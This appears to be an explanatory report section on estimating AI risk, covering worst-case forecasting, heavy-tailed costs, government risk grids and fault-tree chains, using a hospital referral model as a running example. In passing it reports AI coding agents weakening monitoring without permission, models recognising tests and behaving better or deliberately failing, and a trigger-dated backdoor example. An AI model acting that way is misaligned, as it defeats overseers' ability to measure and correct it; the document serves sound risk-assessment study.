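Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that for many distributions log S(ψ) becomes nearly a straight line at high scores. The worst query in n has about a 1/n share above it, so

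log(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. They then substitute a much larger n to predict how bad the worst query is likely to be.

The test of the forecasts used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce a given behaviour. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was outputting a particular sentence containing harmful information, because that sentence's probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that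 fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones.

A smaller experiment sampled repeatedly to look for any answer containing a telltale keyword, which is closer to what an assessor cares about. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time. The method also predicted fairly well when a model would choose power-seeking answers, though only on synthetic multiple-choice questions.

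This is real progress on the problem of scale, because it gives an assessor an estimate where the rule of three gives only an upper bound. But the largest extrapolation they tested was a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. The line depends on ten points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same source.

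Later work has mostly refined the estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 harmful queries into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment (70%), and found that the test set reliably estimated the chance that the worst query in deployment would exceed a given level of harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is designed to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits the rare event into stages, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies the probabilities. Such methods deliberately produce many failures during testing, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. That paper instead trains agents so that an assessor can forecast their worst failures from a small sample. Hilton (2025), in *Low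 probability estimation*, hoped to do better by using the model's internals, but had tried this only on language models of one to four layers, far smaller than commercial ones.

### When the test stops describing the system

The figure of 200 failures a year assumes that future letters resemble the test letters, that failures are independent, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Any of these assumptions can be wrong without anyone noticing.

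If a new disease appears or the local doctors adopt a new template, the 3,000 letters are no longer a fair sample of the model's inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and a 2026 study suggests how much the environment can matter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined about 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software, some from a public dataset and some from the research group's own work. An agent severely weakened a monitoring or review process without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of the group's own. If that means no cases in the group's 3,671 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.08%, less than a twentieth of the public rate. The two sets may have involved different agents as well as different users, but either way, a team that tested only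 on its own traffic would have greatly underestimated the rate in the public sessions.

Failures also cluster, because fifty hospitals using the same model will all make the same mistake, perhaps in the same week, whereas fifty clinicians sorting letters would make different ones. Clustering can also make the test less informative. Suppose the 3,000 letters came from 100 doctors, and the model fails only on certain doctors' writing styles. The test then amounts to 100 independent trials, and up to 3% of doctors could have a style that the model misreads.

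Adding a second model as a check helps less than it seems. If two models each miss one urgent letter in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they would both miss only one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

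An update raises a different problem because it replaces the model the hospital tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that even with ordinary software, a faulty repair could make a program worse by any amount, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be another long run without failures. An engineer can sometimes argue that a repair touched only one part, but retraining a network can change all its weights, so the hospital would have to restart its count from zero. It could reuse the same 3,000 letters with little effort, provided the supplier had not used them to tune the new version.

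The most capable models add evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other tests provide evidence, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to

3 / (n(1 − r))

If r is 0.9, 3,000 clean tests are worth 300. If r is 1, even three million are worth nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reaches a similar conclusion with information theory. If a model adopts one strategy when it infers that it is being tested, and everything testers observe passes through that strategy, then the strategy limits how much they can learn, even if they combine different kinds of test. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

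A model trained only to sort letters is very unlikely to do anything like this, but developers and evaluators take the possibility seriously for general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses evaluation awareness under a separate claim that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its behaviour. METR (2026) reviewed the report and treated evaluation awareness as a weakness in the evidence. One remedy is to study real use, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did partly for this reason, but by then the model is already in a position to do harm.

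### Severity without a list of consequences

For the hospital, severity seems easier to estimate than likelihood. The main harm is delay, and a clinician can say what a six-week delay does to a patient with cancer. Severity is harder to estimate for a general-purpose model. It might draft a contract one minute and run commands on a company's servers the next, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

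*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats the difficulty of estimating likelihood as the central obstacle to assessing catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. An assessor cannot give the likelihood of an event they cannot name. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. It proposes to keep moving events out of the last group by having one team write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. This identifies more possible catastrophes, but nobody can tell how many are still missing.

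Even for familiar harms, the average may not be very informative. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimated the cost of agents' mistakes in 25,400 of its own coding sessions. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) reports that the costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total and the costliest 1% for 20%.

What this implies for larger numbers of sessions depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly large losses become rare. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of a loss greater than z is

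P(loss > z) = (m/z)^α

where m is the smallest loss covered and α sets how fast the chance falls. Each doubling of z divides the chance by the same amount, however large z already is, so enormous losses stay possible. In a "cutoff" version the curve eventually drops much faster. Both versions describe Apollo's data well. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff version and about $760,000 under the plain one. So the data leave a 76-fold uncertainty about the worst case, even though 25,400 sessions is a large sample by the standards of AI testing.

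Total harm can grow even as the failure rate falls. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes costing $10 each and one costing $10,000, for a total of $20,000. If the next version makes 500 of the small mistakes and two of the large ones, the number of mistakes roughly halves but the total cost rises to $25,000. Scheurer and colleagues argue that something like this could happen because testing and training mostly target common, cheap failures. Their figures come from estimated costs in one organisation's coding work, and very costly failures may be rarer or more common in other uses.

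### Medicines and drivers

People accept many things without being able to trace how they work. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without agreeing on how it relieves pain, and driving examiners judge learners by watching them drive. It is reasonable to ask why a trial that is good enough for a medicine shouldn't be good enough for a model.

The rule of three also applies to medicines. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure leaves open a rate of up to one in 1,000, and a popular drug may have millions of users. The system works because monitoring continues after approval, when doctors report suspected cases and regulators can compare them with the number of prescriptions. Carpenter and colleagues point out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so the open question is how often a given drug causes it. Medicine took more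 than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make this possible. A drug also stays the same after the trial, and it cannot act differently because it is being tested.

A driving test is weak evidence on its own, because an examiner can learn almost nothing about a person's chance of causing a fatal crash from forty minutes without one. But the examiner can also rely on what is known about millions of other drivers with similar eyes, reflexes and fear of injury. Candidates do behave better when an examiner is watching, but insurers, courts and the police deal with some of the consequences, and a bad driver can crash only one car at a time.

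AI systems meet these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Referral model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after the test | Yes, if the supplier freezes the version | Rarely for long |
| Assessors know which harms to look for | Mostly | Only in part |
| Somebody counts failures and total use | Only if staff recheck letters sorted as routine | Patchily |
| Failures emerge slowly enough to stop the damage | Usually | Doubtful for the worst harms |
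| The product behaves the same when watched | Almost certainly | Unsafe to assume |

The reply therefore works for some opaque systems, and driverless cars are probably the best example. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how Waymo began with safety drivers in a limited area of suburban Phoenix and expanded from there. Crashes can be counted without tracing the networks, and by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

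Even this record has limits. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had driven all 270 million miles without a death, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on their death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. The miles also span many software versions, so adding them together assumes newer versions are no worse than older ones. A general-purpose model that people put to new uses every week has no equivalent of the fenced-off suburb, and the comparison with medicines mostly fails.

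### Rating the knowledge as well as the risk

An assessor may still have to fill in a likelihood. Terje Aven, a risk researcher, has long argued that a probability means little without a description of the knowledge behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. It recommends giving a range where the evidence does not support a single figure, and stating beside it whether the supporting knowledge is strong, moderate or weak.

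The categories come from a 2009 paper by Roger Flage and Aven. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it. It is weak if any of these is seriously lacking, and moderate in between. The rating describes how much anyone knows, not how well the assessor worked, so a careful assessor may still rate knowledge of a new system as weak.

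Current practice falls well short of this. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that results had no estimate of variability 75% of the time. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" that would present severity, uncertainty and strength of knowledge together, but they have not yet tested whether it improves decisions.

For the referral model, the entry might read: "0 to 200 dangerous failures a year; knowledge weak". A manager who saw the word "weak" might pay to test the model on another 3,000 urgent letters before switching it on, whereas "unlikely" in a grid would not have prompted more testing. But a strict application of Flage and Aven's criteria would rate knowledge of almost any opaque model as weak, because nobody understands how it works. A hospital that had tested nothing would get the same label as one that had tested 3,000 letters, so the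 assessor also needs to record the reasons for the rating. Here, the test covered one version of the model and 3,000 letters, about 300 of them urgent, and nobody has checked the model since the doctors changed their template.

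## How are grids and risk levels used for AI in practice?

Several governments now ask officials to rate an AI project on a risk grid before they use the system, and the resulting risk level determines how much further checking the project gets. Officials have to choose a likelihood category at the start, although the evidence on an opaque model is weakest for likelihood.

### The Australian assessment

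In December 2025, the Australian government made AI impact assessments compulsory for its agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes the policy, gave them until 15 December 2026 to comply. The policy covers any use of AI that could do more than insignificant harm, influence administrative decisions, reach the public without human review or handle personal data. It leaves out incidental uses such as grammar checkers.

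An assessing officer completes a form with twelve sections, each explained in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). The officer describes the problem, the planned use of AI and any alternatives without AI, then rates eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, harm to people or the environment, and loss of public confidence in government. For each risk, the officer picks a likelihood and a consequence (the agency's word for severity), reads the risk level off a grid and explains the choice.

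The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* contains a five-by-five grid, which the agency also used in a 2024 pilot. The grid's likelihood categories are "rare", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "almost certain". The table below rearranges the grid to show which likelihoods produce each level of risk. The current form contains its own grid, so officers should check the cells there.

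| Consequence | Low risk if | Medium risk if | High risk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | rare to possible | likely or almost certain | never |
| Minor | rare or unlikely | possible to almost certain | never |
| Moderate | rare | unlikely to likely | almost certain |
| Major | never | rare or unlikely | possible to almost certain |
| Severe | never | rare | unlikely to almost certain |

This grid avoids some of the faults that Cox identified, because no high cell touches a low one in the original layout. It rates rare but severe events as medium, whereas Cox's colouring would rate them as low. The choice of medium is probably deliberate.

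If all eight risks are low, the assessment can end there once an approving officer agrees. Otherwise the assessing officer must complete the other eight sections, change the project until every rating is low, or abandon it. According to ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers, a high rating also brings oversight by a board or senior executive and a yearly review.

The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. Officers must choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and they must rate the risk as it stands before any new safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment* shows that officers in the pilot took planned safeguards into account, so a safeguard not yet built could lower the rating and spare the project a full assessment.

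The form's questions about explainability are in section 8, which officers do not have to complete for a project rated low. An officer who underestimates the likelihood of failure because the model is opaque may therefore never have to answer those questions.

### Rating the referral model

The Australian pilot's likelihood bands, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, define "rare" as a probability under 5% and "almost certain" as 91% or more. The description of "almost certain" refers to "the foreseeable future", but the one for "rare" gives no period.

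The officer first has to decide which event the probability describes. If it is the wrong sorting of a particular letter, the test on 3,000 letters puts the probability at no more than about 0.1%, which is "rare". If it is at least one dangerous failure in a year, the answer depends on λ, the average number of such failures a year:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)

The test is consistent with any λ from 0 to about 200. At 200, a failure is practically certain. The probability drops below 5% only if λ is below about 0.05, which is one failure every twenty years. With a moderate consequence, the rating could therefore be low, medium or high.

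Two officers could reach opposite ratings from the same test without either making an arithmetic mistake. One sees no failures in 3,000 letters and chooses "rare", which gives a low rating. The other uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, finds only a 1.5% chance of a year without a failure, and chooses "almost certain", which gives a high rating.

By the rule of three, further testing would have to cover about 250,000 letters without a failure just to rule out "almost certain", and about 12 million, or nearly 60 years of the hospital's post, to establish "rare". In practice the model gets "high" because of the instruction to choose the higher rating. This result is cautious, but almost any opaque model that handles many cases would get it, however carefully the agency had tested it.

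The consequence is also hard to rate. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, moderate harm means "noticeable negative effects on the public", while major harm includes "potentially lasting damage". A late cancer diagnosis can do lasting damage, and a major consequence gives a risk rating of medium to high. But the table classes "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" as minor. An officer might reasonably treat one missed letter as isolated and 200 as major. The number of failures would then affect both the likelihood and the consequence.

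The likelihood bands are coarsest for rare events. A severe outcome gets a medium rating whether its chance is 4% or one in a billion, because both count as "rare". This hardly matters for a grammar checker, but it matters a great deal for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

### The UK toolkit and the international frameworks

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, is for teams that design, buy or run AI systems. A team scores a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. It then compares the risk with its organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk of each kind the organisation will accept. The toolkit calls risk appetite the hardest part to define.

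The UK uses the same five likelihood words as Australia but gives most of them different meanings:

| Likelihood | Australia (2024 pilot) | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 91% and above | over 80% |
| Likely | 61–90% | 50–80% |
| Possible | 31–60% | 20–50% |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 5–20% |
| Rare | under 5% | under 5% |

A 55% chance is "possible" in one country and "likely" in the other, so anyone comparing their ratings needs the percentages. With an impact of 3, the referral model could score from 3 to 15 on the UK scale.

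Krisper's objection to multiplying category numbers applies here. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and an almost certain event with negligible impact (5 × 1) both score 5. The Australian grid also rates both the same, as medium. Teams may weight some categories of risk more heavily to reflect their priorities, but this adds another choice that can change the order of the list.

The toolkit acknowledges "a lack of historical data" on AI and recommends combining service records, tests of the model, expert judgement, and trials in a safe environment. It also advises teams to keep reassessing risk, because an AI system has no final version to validate.

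Unlike the Australian form, it makes poor transparency and explainability a category of risk from the start. Teams must ask whether they can explain how the model makes decisions, and whether they need to. This puts opacity on the risk register, but it fits awkwardly there because it is a known condition, not an event that may or may not happen. The hospital would have to enter something like "a patient asks for reasons and staff cannot give them". A separate entry for opacity also doesn't show how far the team should widen its likelihood estimates for the other risks.

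The international frameworks leave more to the user. In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST recognises that opacity makes risk harder to measure, but it prescribes neither a grid nor an acceptable level of risk. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes NIST's approach as flexible and dependent on context. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 to AI and, according to a template from the vendor Nexacu, follows the older standard clause for clause. An organisation that already uses a grid under ISO 31000 can therefore apply it to AI, but the grid's faults will carry over too.

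### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into broad classes with different rules for each. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and places few requirements on the rest. The high-risk class includes AI in medical devices and in decisions about jobs or access to essential services, so it would probably include the referral model.

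Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. Risk management must cover foreseeable risks from intended use and misuse, as well as risks that emerge after release. The article doesn't prescribe a grid or a formula.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Suppliers planning for Article 9 can check the date in the amended Act.

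The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society. But the Act doesn't specify which tests count as evidence about these risks, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*.

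A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each. They may express the estimate as a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, so a grid with verbal categories is acceptable even for the most capable models. Companies also set their own capability thresholds, which work differently.

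### Scenarios in place of fixed classes

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the Act assigns risk mainly by technology and broad field of use. As a result, its rules may be too strict for some applications and too lax for others. Their paper is about the draft Act, but the final version kept the same basic risk classes.

Their alternative borrows from the IPCC's work on climate risk. The assessor describes a concrete scenario and examines four things that determine the risk. At the hospital, the hazard is a wrongly sorted letter, and exposure is the number of patients whose letters go through the model. Vulnerability depends on how fast a patient's disease progresses and whether they can chase an appointment. The response is what staff do to catch mistakes. The assessor also considers how these factors affect one another, and how the AI risk combines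 with other risks, such as a shortage of specialists.

Suppose two hospitals buy the same model. In one, a nurse rereads the routine pile within two days, and in the other nobody looks at it for six weeks. The Act puts both uses in the same class, but the scenario method rates the first as less risky. Novelli and colleagues suggest that organisations could use this method to run the risk management system that Article 9 requires, or to challenge a high-risk classification.

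They add a test of proportionality, which weighs the values that a safeguard protects against those it restricts. The test comes from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose "Weight Formula" they call promising for assessing effects on fundamental rights. For two principles, i and j, it is:

weight of i relative to j = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

I measures how seriously the decision affects the principle, usually scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. W is the principle's importance in the abstract. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, scored 1, ½ or ¼. If the result is above 1, principle i prevails.

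Suppose the question is whether the hospital must have a nurse reread every routine letter. Let i be patient safety and j the hospital's interest in saving staff time, and give them equal abstract importance. Without rereading, the harm to patients could be serious (4). Nobody disputes that rereading imposes a moderate burden (2). If the evidence of harm is reliable, the result is 4/2 = 2 and the safeguard is justified, but if the evidence is weak, the result drops to (4 × ¼)/2 = ½ and the safeguard is not justified.

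Poor knowledge therefore weakens the case for the safeguard, whereas under the Australian rule it raises the rating. This is a serious drawback for opaque systems, where evidence about harm is usually weak. Novelli and colleagues also compare the Act with the British principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, which favours safety. It is usually read to mean that an operator may stop adding safeguards only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

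### Do assessors agree with one another?

An AI system's rating on a risk grid can depend partly on who assesses it. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied people who used grids to rate the hazards of public leisure activities and travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt traced much of this disagreement to differences in beliefs and worldview, which better definitions alone are unlikely to remove. These hazards were familiar, and people may well disagree more about a model that nobody can explain.

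Murphy and Matthews argue that companies have particular reasons to rate AI risks too low. Teams tend to be optimistic about their own projects, and the first estimate anyone mentions tends to anchor later ones. A high rating may also delay a launch or require spending on controls.

Murphy and Matthews propose replacing the two overall judgements with 64 factors that an assessor can check. For example, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how often similar incidents have happened, instead of asking how likely a biased outcome is. The method adds up the scores for likelihood and impact separately. Interpretability is one of the likelihood factors, so an opaque model gets a worse score.

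This should make ratings more consistent, because two people can check the same documents, but it may not make them more accurate. Everyone might agree that the hospital has thorough documentation and a recent test, yet the total could still be a poor guide to the number of missed letters. Somebody also has to decide how much each factor counts, and a new kind of system may have no record of failures to check those weights against.

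New South Wales has also tried to leave less to judgement. The iTnews article *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that the state replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that automatically determines the level of oversight, which could cut assessment time from days to under half an hour. Identical answers will now produce identical ratings, but officials can still disagree about how to answer.

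Another approach is to pool many experts' opinions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The study relied on experts because many of these risks have not yet materialised, so there are no past rates. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome, for example more than a million deaths, at more than 10% between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continued. On the Australian grid, all 18 would be high risks, because a severe consequence is high risk at any probability of 5% or more. The grid therefore could not help a government decide which to tackle first.

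Neither study shows how consistently officials rate a particular AI system. Ball and Watt's raters were not assessing AI, and the 272 experts were rating broad risks. A direct test would be to give several officials the same model and documents, and count how often they chose the same cell.

### Tying ratings to evidence

Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, that lets readers trace a rating back to test results. It covers 18 models and groups 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the code of practice's four risks. Each model gets a score and a grade from F− to A+, where higher means safer.

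The original version of each item doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have seen it in training. Instead, the dashboard uses four rewordings and a longer scenario that sets the request in a realistic job, with documents and pressure to finish a task. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of these changes preserved the original harm. Most of the graders were language models, which agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other (0.78 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This agreement was about whether an answer was safe, a much narrower question than how risky a model is.

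Readers can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its lowest result on each item. Switching to the worst case lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that answers safely 95% of the time under each of five independent conditions answers safely under all five only 77% of the time. Adding more conditions would lower the worst-case score further, even if the model stayed the same.

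A slider controls how much the model's general capability counts:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is capability and w is the weight the reader chooses. Take a capable model with s = 80 and c = 60, and a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 they score 80 and 60. At w = 0.5 they score about 57 and 69, so the order reverses. The dashboard shows the chosen weight, whereas a grid normally leaves it implicit in somebody's judgement.

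The grades summarise how models answered certain questions. They aren't estimates of likelihood or severity, because they don't account for how many people will ask such questions or what would happen next. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

Mougan and colleagues ask how much evidence a regulator may demand, given that producing it costs money. They translate EU law's requirement that measures be proportionate into three tests. An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator useful information about the risk, so it must be realistic, sensitive to real differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if any less burdensome evaluation would be less informative. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides.

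One example is the risk that an attacker uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. A cheap test called HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it would succeed. A regulator could start with this test and require more realistic and expensive ones, such as BountyBench or CyberGym, only if the model passes or there are other signs of higher risk. This approach assumes that the model is trying to pass. If it recognises the test and deliberately fails, the result gives false reassurance.

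Under this approach, low confidence in a risk estimate is a reason to keep testing. That seems better than automatically raising the rating or discounting the harm when a system is opaque, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to measure how informative an evaluation is or to weigh that against its burden. If a test on 3,000 urgent letters found no failures, the hospital would learn a great deal, but the new upper bound of about 20 failures a year would still be "almost certain" on the Australian scale, so the rating would stay at high.

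## Can a chain of causes with numbers replace the grid?

A risk model is an explicit chain of causes from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or a range attached to each step. It can show progress that would leave the hospital's rating on the Australian grid unchanged. For an AI system, the chain replaces one large judgement about likelihood with several smaller ones, some of which don't involve the opaque part. Somebody still has to estimate how often the opaque part fails, and for general-purpose models, most of the other numbers currently come from expert opinion too.

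### Splitting a harm into steps

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards. The assessor writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what could bring it about, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching events whose frequency somebody knows. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

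P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

An event tree runs the other way, starting with an event such as a loss of coolant and branching according to whether each safeguard works. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to use both methods, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

For the hospital, the top event is serious harm to a patient whose urgent letter went to the routine pile. Three things must all happen: the letter goes to the wrong pile, nobody catches it, and the delay does damage. The first has an OR gate under it, because the scanner might drop a page, a filter might reject the letter or the network might misread it. An engineer can follow the scanner branch down to rollers and lamps and look up how often each one fails. The network branch stops at the network, which has no smaller parts with known failure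 rates. The hospital has to estimate the network's failure rate by testing, but it can complete the rest of the tree without understanding the network.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an assessor goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part can fail, the causes and effects of each failure, how people would notice it, and what would prevent or limit it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI, with entries for mislabelled training data, software tools that time out and staff who don't know whom to alert. An assessor can fill in most of these without knowing how the model works. The entries for the model itself, such as "hallucination" and "brittleness", name kinds of bad output. Engineers understand valves well enough to be fairly sure that sticking open, sticking shut and leaking are the only ways one can fail, but nobody can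 be that sure of a list of failures for a neural network.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticised early attempts to apply FMEA and fault trees to AI. Both methods suit hardware, whose parts fail randomly, at rates engineers have measured. Software fails because of design faults, which only a design change can remove. Khlaaf therefore considered it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and thought that trying to do so would distract engineers from the design.

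This is right about parts, but it goes too far if it means that an AI model has no failure rate. Letters arrive more or less at random, so some fraction of them will trigger a fault. That fraction depends on both the model and the letters, so nobody can look it up in a catalogue.

Khlaaf also recommended writing down an "operational design domain", a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The hospital could specify typed English letters about adults from local doctors. General-purpose models had no such boundary, and Khlaaf argued that this made their risks intractable to evaluate.

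Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, study who controls what instead of which part breaks. They first list the people with a stake in the system and the losses to avoid, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains. They then map the instructions and feedback that pass between people and machines, ask when each instruction would be dangerous, and look for reasons why a person or machine might give it then. At the hospital, analysts with no knowledge of the network could find that nobody tells the team running the model when a "routine" patient turns out to have cancer.

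Opacity becomes an obstacle at the last step, when analysts ask why the model would label an urgent letter as routine. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that the same step can require different considerations for an interpretable linear model and an opaque generative one. With a linear model, an analyst could see how much weight "coughing blood" carries. STPA is also labour-intensive, and it produces safety requirements, not probabilities.

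### The referral letters as a chain

The top of the hospital's fault tree is enough for a calculation. The original test left a range of 0 to 200 dangerous failures a year. Suppose clinicians estimate a 10–50% chance that nobody catches a given error in time, and a 5–20% chance that an uncaught error does serious harm. Then

serious harms a year = failures × chance nobody catches the error × chance of serious harm

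The lowest figures give 0 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0, and the highest give 200 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 20. The hospital should therefore expect between 0 and 20 serious harms a year.

That is a wide range, but the chain can be used to find the best way to narrow it. If the hospital tested 30,000 letters without a failure, the rule of three would cut the top of the failure range from 200 to 20, and the top of the harm range from 20 to 2. Research on the other two steps could not lower the top of the harm range as far. If the hospital learned that the chance of missing an error was only 10%, the top would still be 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4. If it learned that the chance of serious harm was at the bottom of its range, the top would be 5.

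So the larger test is the one to run, and 3,000 urgent letters would work as well as 30,000 ordinary ones. If it found ten failures in 30,000 letters, that would suggest about 67 a year, and the hospital would finally have good evidence that the true figure was above zero.

Multiplying the three highest figures assumes that all three values are at their worst at once. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a value at random from each range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the hospital treats every failure rate as equally plausible before the test, as Littlewood and Strigini's formula does, and every value within the other two ranges as equally likely. The average is then about 2.5 serious harms a year, and 95% of the results fall below about nine. These figures look more exact than "0 to 20", but the extra precision comes from the assumptions,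 because the hospital has collected no new evidence.

The number for each step must also apply to the cases that reach that step. A nurse might catch 80% of misfiled letters in general but far fewer of those misfiled by the model, because odd shorthand can lead both to misread the same letter. The hospital therefore needs the catch rate for the model's mistakes.

### Harm without a failure

The hospital's chain covers only harm that begins with a mistake. In November 2026, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) set out separate equations for three routes to harm. In them, E is an average, L is the loss per use, and the vertical bar means "given". All the quantities apply to one configuration of the system, including its tools and safeguards.

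Harm from failure: E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

Harm from intended behaviour: E[L] = P(N) × E[S | N]

Harm from misuse: E[L] = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × E[S | success]

F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards, and S is the size of the harm. N is harm from behaviour that meets every requirement. The hospital's calculation follows the first equation, except that it counts serious harms instead of measuring their size.

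The second equation would cover patients with severe joint pain. Suppose the hospital's rules class them as routine, the model applies the rules perfectly, and some patients lose their jobs while they wait. A test that counts wrong labels would not detect this. Misuse might begin when local doctors discover that the words "weight loss" move a letter up the queue. If they add those words to letters that don't warrant them, urgent patients will wait longer. Old letters can't show how often this will happen, because the doctors' behaviour depends on the new system. Srivastava makes the same point about misuse in general.

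One of R-BED's eight rules requires the risk that remains after tested safeguards to be recorded as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never silently zero", even if nobody has measured it. The hospital would write "at most 20 serious harms a year" for failures and would probably abstain on the other two routes. On an ordinary risk register, it might leave those two out, and a reader would assume there was nothing to report.

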